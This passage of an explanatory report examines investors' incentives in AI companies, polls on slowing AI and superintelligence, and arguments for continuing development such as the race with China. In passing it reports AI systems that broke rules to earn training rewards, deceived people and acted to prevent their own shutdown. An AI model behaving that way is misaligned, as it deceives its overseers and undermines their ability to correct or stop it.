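Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that the danger might help AI companies. He reasoned that if AI can break into any computer network, companies and governments that could once choose whether to buy AI will need it to defend themselves. This makes sense for hacking, where a bank can buy a better defence against its attackers. It works less well for loss of control, since a customer who fears that nobody can control powerful AI gains little by buying more of it. To the extent that Singh is right, warnings attract funding rather than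 scare investors away.

Investors saw ways the warnings could cost them money. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Axios that some feared the White House would respond by taking a share of the company. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research asked what misbehaving models would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Byron Deeter, whose firm Bessemer Venture Partners had invested in Anthropic, dismissed the reaction to the September document as people "just reacting to a draft", but the final version contained much the same warning.

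These are a few people whom journalists happened to call, and some of them analyse companies without buying their shares. They also have clients, who may not want to hear a fund manager say he is financing something that could destroy humanity. Still, their remarks fit the idea that investors keep the gains while everyone shares the losses better than the idea that investors disbelieve the warnings. An investor who disbelieved the warnings would presumably say they were wrong, but these people mostly said that dealing with them was someone else's job.

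### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion, even if OpenAI built AI that could do all human work. Neuron Makers' *The Schism* presents the restructuring as the start of the quarrel that led to Anthropic's founding.

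The company's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence. It also warned that they might lose everything. The cap on returns weakened the profit motive where it would otherwise be strongest. An ordinary shareholder might accept a greater danger for a chance at 1,000 times her money, but a capped investor gained nothing beyond 100 times.

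Investors wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and kept the power to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had set conditions, including that directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

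Investors who wanted a cap on enormous profits removed presumably thought such profits were possible. This suggests they didn't believe AI would never amount to much, but it doesn't show whether they also believed it was dangerous. They also had more mundane reasons to want the change, since ordinary shares are easier to value and sell, and later investors faced lower caps than the first ones did.

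OpenAI's investors used their bargaining power to change its legal form within a year or so. They could have used the same power to ask for more spending on safety or slower releases. Anthropic's new shareholders have less bargaining power because they have already invested their money and the founders can outvote them.

### Limited liability and insurance

The owners of a company have limited liability, which means that they can lose what they paid for their shares but, with rare exceptions, do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose someone buys 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price, for $8,300. She sees a 90% chance that they double in value and a 10% chance that one of the company's models causes a disaster that costs $10 trillion but leaves most people alive. If the disaster happens, her shares become worthless and she loses $8,300. On average she still makes a profit:

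90% × $8,300 − 10% × $8,300 = $6,640

Suppose the owners had to pay for the damage in proportion to their shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so she would owe about $75,000 on top of losing her shares. She would lose roughly $900 on average and would do better not to invest. The disaster is equally likely and equally costly in both cases, but under limited liability other people bear nearly all of the cost.

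Anthropic could not pay either. Its cash at the end of September and the money from the share sale total about $240 billion, which would cover 2.4% of the damage if no other creditor had a claim. A company that cannot lose more than it owns has too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Unlimited liability would give investors a reason to care about disasters short of extinction, and some of the precautions against those would also reduce the risk of extinction. It would not directly remedy extinction itself, because nobody would be left to collect damages. It would also deter people from buying shares in almost any company, which is the main argument for limited liability.

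Insurance can make a company pay for its risks in advance. A careless chemical plant is charged higher premiums, for example, so its owner saves money by taking care. This works badly for AI because insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

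Some insurers are withdrawing from smaller AI risks as well. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion covering almost any use of AI. Insurers can cope with one large claim, but if thousands of customers rely on the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

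The exclusions show that insurers, whose job is to price risk, do not want to cover the risks of AI. They are weak evidence about extinction, because insurers worry about claims they might have to pay, and they would pay none after an extinction. The exclusions leave more of the cost of an accident with AI companies and their customers, and with the victims once the companies run out of money.

### Shareholder votes and savers who never chose

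Shareholders can also put questions about AI to a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American federation of trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and on any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won about 43%. Both failed, though their support was high for proposals that management opposed. Neither was about extinction, and a shareholder can support a request for a report without wanting the company to build anything more slowly.

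Such votes matter less where founders hold special shares, as they do at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times.

Many people own shares in AI companies without having chosen to. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, in proportion to the company's size, and many workplace pensions put savers into such funds unless they choose something else. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, so anyone with an S&P 500 fund indirectly owned a little of Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, another such list, after 15 trading days,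 or around the second week of December 2026. If it joins, funds that track the list will have to buy its shares whatever their managers think of its warnings.

Most of that money goes to earlier shareholders rather than Anthropic, because the funds buy existing shares. Their buying still supports the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise more. Fund managers normally cast the shareholder votes. A saver who objects to superintelligence can usually switch funds, but she would have to know what she owned, and most broad funds hold the same large technology companies.

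Owning shares through a pension fund is not evidence of what savers believe. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares in Anthropic's sale were set aside for individual investors. Those buyers chose the company by name, but a teacher whose pension fund buys the same shares in December may be among the people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

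## What opinion surveys show about public support

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but about half use chatbots, and most want their country to stay ahead of China.

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the danger of AI as well as the pace of its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico poll by the London firm Public First. Reuters and Ipsos ran another poll. In the table, questions in quotation marks use the pollster's own wording, and the others are paraphrased.

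| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned or not at all 25% |
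| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
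| Reuters/Ipsos | Autumn | 1,277 | Is slowing down good? Does safety or staying ahead come first? | Good 55%, safety first 73% |

These opinions probably predate the September uproar. In a Pew Research Center study from June, 63% of respondents said that AI was advancing too quickly (Mitchell, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*, 2026). The share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. The larger change came earlier, as the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

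*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked different questions and finds more negative than positive answers in each. The size of the gap depends on the choices offered. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited; 37% chose that option, and only 9% were mainly excited. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good had no such middle option, and 34% gave the positive answer.

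### How many people believe in the danger

Almost three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening. Fewer people agree with stronger statements. The table adds a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

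| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| There is at least a significant risk that it does | 37% | The Blaze |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

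Politico's 17% figure needs some caution, because the poll was online and some of the 17% may have clicked without much thought. Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to take surveys, because such samples can be badly wrong on extreme statements. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

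Still, only a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were unconcerned, and 11% were not concerned at all, so confident disbelief is a minority view among American adults. Polls like these cannot show how likely people think extinction is, because few include a question that asks for a probability. They also reveal little about the views of the people who direct most of the money, because a random sample of 1,200 adults will contain few fund managers and probably no chief executive of a technology company.

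In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears misuse by a hostile government might want their own country to have the stronger AI.

### Slower, but ahead of China

CBS News found that most Americans think the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. They also expect AI to help with medical and scientific discoveries. In an earlier survey, from August 2024, 44% expected AI to improve medical care and 19% expected it to worsen care, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026).

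People can hold these views and still want AI to slow down. If the United States is a year ahead, it could lose six months and still be first. A rule that applied to both countries would slow them without changing which one leads. People who hope for a cure for cancer may be willing to wait a little longer for it. The questions about pace in the first table don't specify what China would do in the meantime, so a respondent can answer "slow down" with any of these situations in mind.

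When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and other goals, people usually favor safety by a wide margin. Gallup found that 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% would develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup ran that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological competitiveness and had no obvious reason to want this result. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

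But Gallup and Quinnipiac told respondents that safety would mean slower development, which is easier to accept than losing to a rival. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates a more cautious path, asked about the rivalry directly. It found that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME. The more popular answer assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay there. When the institute instead offered a choice between a careful approach and being first, 75% chose the careful approach, 25 points more than had chosen restrictions in the same poll.

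Wording changes the result just as much when China is not mentioned. In July 2023 the same institute found 72% in favour of slowing AI down and 8% in favour of speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Another survey that year, which Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares with it, found 49% who thought that AI was developing too fast. Early in 2024 a third pollster first told people that speeding up could make life better and the economy richer, and that others wanted to slow down for safety. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% then leaned towards slowing down, 24% towards speeding up and 29% towards neither. Hearing a reason for speed may have persuaded some people, or made those who already favoured it more comfortable with saying so. (Experiments that test the arguments themselves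 come later.)

Support for stopping AI varies most of all, and a politician could truthfully cite any of the following figures as the public's view. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, which also offered "slow down" as an option, 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Politico offered only a pause or carrying on, and 48% chose the pause. When an October 2025 poll asked people to rate an "immediate pause" on its own, lasting until developers prove advanced AI safe, 64% supported it.

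Americans care about competition, but they rank it below safety. None of these polls shows whether they would still want to slow AI development if that meant China built superintelligence first.

### Whether to build superintelligence at all

The October 2025 poll is the most detailed one on superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute published it alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a ban whose signatories included five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bryson Gillette, the consultancy that conducted the poll, gives the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The 2,000 respondents read a description of superintelligence, which the poll called "superhuman AI", and read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

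Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of these respondents said nobody should ever develop such AI, and a further 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Two thirds of all respondents called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 58% said the same about ending disease, aging and death, but only 16% wanted to go ahead under present conditions. If people had accepted the danger for these benefits, that share should have been far higher. The public's answers therefore fit conditional support much better than acceptance of the danger. They don't show how much risk people would tolerate, because "safe" might mean a 5% chance of extinction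 to one person and one in a million to another.

The poll has other weaknesses. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, people rated a long list of dangers and benefits before giving their overall position. No group answered in the opposite order, so nobody can tell how much difference that made. Some respondents also seem to have misread the questions. About 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but many probably meant that extinction would be bad.

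Some respondents also supported proposals that are hard to reconcile. While 64% supported the immediate pause, even more supported regulating AI like software, which sounds much less restrictive. At least 28% must have supported both. People can easily agree to each sensible-sounding proposal in turn, so the question that made them choose one position is more informative than the 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development.

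The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasizes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In the group that scored highest on AI knowledge, 72% wanted a ban or proof of safety first, compared with 49% in the lowest. But the pollster tested knowledge of what AI can already do, and the answers it counted as correct included that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things have more reason to be cautious, so part of the gap comes from how the pollster scored knowledge.

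*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey that asked Americans about slowing AI down and banning advanced AI. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more likely to support both measures. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to want restrictions. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

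Bostrom's calculations imply that older people should be most in favor of an early launch. In the October 2025 poll, however, opponents of building superhuman AI under present conditions were older than average, and supporters were younger. A year later, AP-NORC found more worry among people under 30 than among those over 60. That looks closer to Bostrom's prediction, but concern about jobs may explain it. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years before. Neither pattern is good evidence that ordinary people are making his kind of calculation.

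### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans say AI's current effect on society is mixed, while 35% say it is negative and 10% positive. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports that Gallup found a similar divide and named it the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to worry more about the future.

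People can be excited about AI in general without supporting superintelligence. A farmer who likes a translation app, for example, may have no view about machines that outperform every scientist. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI?* also warns against generalizing from the countries that pollsters study most.

Opinion in China matters most for the race, but there is little evidence about it. A KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023, found that 86% of people in China had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom, as Axios reported. This doesn't measure whether Chinese citizens want to race, and they may hesitate to criticize their government to a pollster. Even if they answered frankly, they might be relaxed about rapid development because they expect the state to control it,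 or they might readily accept a limit if the state imposed one. In Bullock and colleagues' American data, people who trusted the government more tended to support restrictions more.

### What mattered to voters in November 2026

Opinions put pressure on governments only if people act on them, and few Americans rank AI among their main concerns. In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and didn't list AI, only about 2% thought it likely and did. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely to list AI than other voters were, at roughly 7% compared with about 5%.

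These voters may not really believe what they told the pollster, or they may see nothing to vote for. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and two thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway. Speaking about AI, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Poll answers alone can't distinguish weak belief from resignation, and anyone who wants a common rule would need to respond very differently to each.

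In the midterm elections of 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In an NBC poll from October, 3% named AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's list of what drove people's votes, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) adds that the same respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries needed a crackdown.

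Yet Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. This is compatible with NBC's October poll because a voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors. The exit poll is better evidence that people cared, while the October poll is better evidence of how AI would rank against the cost of living if a politician had to choose between them.

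Voters were far more decisive when data centres were on the ballot. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the side opposing the industry won 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. But Democrats had a strong year in general, and Reason notes that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

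Opponents of data centres worry chiefly about electricity prices, and also about water, noise and tax breaks for the companies, so these votes were mostly not about extinction. Residents can vote to keep a data centre out of their town and be content to see it built in the next county. The ballots show that people will restrict the industry when the harm is visible and local and they have a direct vote. So far, they have seen no harm from superintelligence and have had no vote on it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of the backlash after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

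### Using AI while wanting it slowed

More than a billion people use AI. In the United States, 49% of adults used chatbots at least occasionally in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to Mitchell. One could argue that this use is better evidence of what the public thinks of AI than what people tell pollsters.

Americans grew more worried about AI as its use spread, which suggests that using AI does not show support for building stronger AI. Pew found that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 12% must do both. That share would be 31% if chatbot users were as likely as other adults to hold that view. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments, told the Associated Press that she is deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating it. She also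 rejected the argument that the United States has to do something because China is doing it.

AI users are more favourable than other people, though. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group. Of the people who were content with how companies are developing superhuman AI, 42% used AI every day. This may be partly because using AI reassures people and partly because enthusiasts use it more. Even among daily users, heavily regulated development was one of the three most popular approaches, so frequent use is at best a weak sign of support for unrestricted development.

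People can also have good reasons to use AI products while wanting the companies that make them to slow down. A student who gives up chatbots falls behind classmates who still use them, without noticeably slowing OpenAI. An office worker may have no choice if her employer has built AI into the job. Both are in much the same position as a small investor who buys shares in AI companies despite fearing extinction. Whether their use counts as consent is a separate question.

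Developers can spend a subscription fee on training the next model whether or not the subscriber wants that model. Customers also move to stronger models quickly, as Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old shows. This is evidence that they want better tools, and perhaps the next version of them, but not that they want superintelligence, which none of them has yet been able to buy.

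## The arguments made for continuing, and tests of whether they persuade

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down. People who want development to continue give six main reasons: the danger is unreal or exaggerated, China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, nobody can stop development, the benefits are too great to delay, careful companies should build superintelligence first, and it would be no loss if AI succeeded humanity. Any of these might persuade someone who had doubts, but it can also give someone who had already decided to continue a respectable way to justify that decision.

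### The danger is unreal or exaggerated

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the sceptics' case from the historical record. It argues that sixty years after I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, neither recursive self-improvement nor AI that schemes against people had appeared, while AI was already eliminating jobs and concentrating power. If a danger should give early signs and decades pass without any, it is reasonable to consider it less likely.

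The argument depends on the signs being absent, but some have since appeared, though none is the runaway process Good described. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already speed up their own research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward in training, and others that deceived people.

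The political scientist James Fearon raises a different doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define something that people are assumed to be unable to conceive of yet. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their example shows that a danger can exist before anyone understands it, but it gives no reason to think any particular danger is more likely.

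Someone who doubts the warnings can favour continuing without being certain they are wrong, because in Jones's calculations faster growth alone can make a small risk worth taking.

### China will build it otherwise

Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, predicts that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His remark is unusual because he grants that AI may not do what its makers intend, yet considers that risk smaller than the risk of moving too slowly. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes all three in order to disagree with them.

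Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful version of this argument in June 2024 (discussed by Rendall and colleagues). He feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, so it matters who builds it first. He also argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by pausing development to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. Amodei reasons similarly in his essay on pacing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

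This argument works only if China is willing and able to overtake a slower America, and Americans use their lead to work on safety. A Chinese victory must also be worse than the extra danger that racing creates.

### Who says there is a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk had some basis, since China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

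Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of technology companies citing China to seek public money or looser rules. In 2017 Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, where it cited China to argue for looser copyright rules and more data centres. The article's author worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a later study.

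Companies have also cited competition with China to support opposite policies. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China so that America keeps its lead, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The argument can be true even though it benefits the people who make it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says it rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer. On the second, he argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and cites environmental standards for cars. That is a fair defence of testing and reporting requirements, but it does little to support pacing rules, which are meant to slow development.

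Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: America might lose anyway, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) address the second in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the assumptions that would justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a state about to lose the race has reason to attack before its rival gains that advantage. If superintelligence would not be decisive, there is less to gain by racing.

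Preventive war is the least certain of the three dangers. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and that attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be hard to contemplate.

### What China is pursuing

China's public plans contain little about superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither superintelligence nor AGI, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan published in March 2026 includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build superintelligence would need. China leads in some kinds of adoption, and installs 54% of the world's new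 industrial robots, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models lead to AGI and think AGI would need a body.

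Public documents can't establish what China would do if America stopped, because a government could hide a project or change its plans. The argument also has some force even if China isn't racing, since Chinese companies that keep releasing better models could eventually overtake an American industry that stood still.

### How far behind China is

The estimates come from four news outlets. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government study, and The Decoder reports one by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects figures from autumn 2026. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives its view in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

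| Who made the estimate | Chinese models | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading open models, such as GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months, and widening | The Decoder |
| Epoch AI, a research group | GLM 5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, many of them Chinese | 3–6 months, which may grow to 9 | Tom's Hardware |
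| China Daily, October 2026 | Top models | About 3% in performance | China Daily |

The estimates in months are fairly close on the size of the gap but differ on whether it is growing. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

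The 3% figure is not very informative because the percentage gap depends on the test. Abiri had already reported a 2% gap in 2025, although China Daily calls 3% the smallest on record. On a November 2026 index cited by Tom's Hardware, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks China's advantages in electricity and AI talent are less impressive than they sound. Tests don't measure these advantages, and some people expect them to help China catch up. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power. It trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

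With a six-month lead over China, America may be able to slow down for more than six months. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese developers achieve on their own from what they take from America, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the answers of another). Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

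Suppose American developers are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months of their usual progress. If Chinese developers keep working at the Americans' usual speed, they make twelve months of progress and catch up. But if half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, and that half slows as American progress does, they make only nine months of progress and stay three months behind. If America also stops the copying, they make six months of progress and the lead does not shrink. Nobody knows what share of Chinese progress comes from copying, but it matters as much as the size of the lead.

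The claim that Americans would use their lead for safety is more doubtful. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how big it had to be before the US could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, extending it will not make the US more cautious.

The China argument is therefore strong against a long American halt that leaves Chinese developers free to continue, but weak against a slowdown of a few months. But such a short slowdown might not achieve much, because most of the benefit in Gan's model came from much longer delays. Anyone who accepts both points should want a rule that includes China. Chinese officials have also warned about threats from AI, according to The Korea Times. The main difficulty is checking that each side complies.

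### Nobody can stop it

In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of superhuman AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). There is a serious case that it is inevitable. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Limits on advanced chips would then stop working.

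But something inevitable can still be worth delaying. Everyone dies eventually, yet people pay doctors to postpone death. The inevitability argument supports continuing at full speed only if the years gained by delaying would be useless, and they would be useful if researchers spent them learning how to control such systems. For now, frontier models also need large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies have.

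AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that AI's apparent inevitability is partly a story, and that the story of a race with China helps American companies win government support. Amodei doesn't seem to think the pace is beyond control, since he called for a slowdown later the same year.

### The benefits are too great to delay

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in The Economist that AI could raise the baseline of human wealth and well-being, and that "just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it". Bostrom makes a stronger version of this argument by counting the people who will die while AI development is delayed.

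Schmidt's wording implies that the mere possibility of a great benefit demands action, but the same reasoning would make the mere possibility of extinction demand restraint, so the two have to be compared. That comparison also has to be between getting superintelligence now and getting it later. Most people alive today would still get most of the benefits after a delay of a few years. Those who would die in the meantime have a real grievance, but some delay often comes out best even in Bostrom's calculations. Some benefits may also come from AI well short of superintelligence, such as tools that help to find drugs.

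### Careful companies should lead

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better that the most careful developer builds it first. That developer can study the strongest systems and take precautions that a reckless rival would skip. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, much depends on the character of the leading developer.

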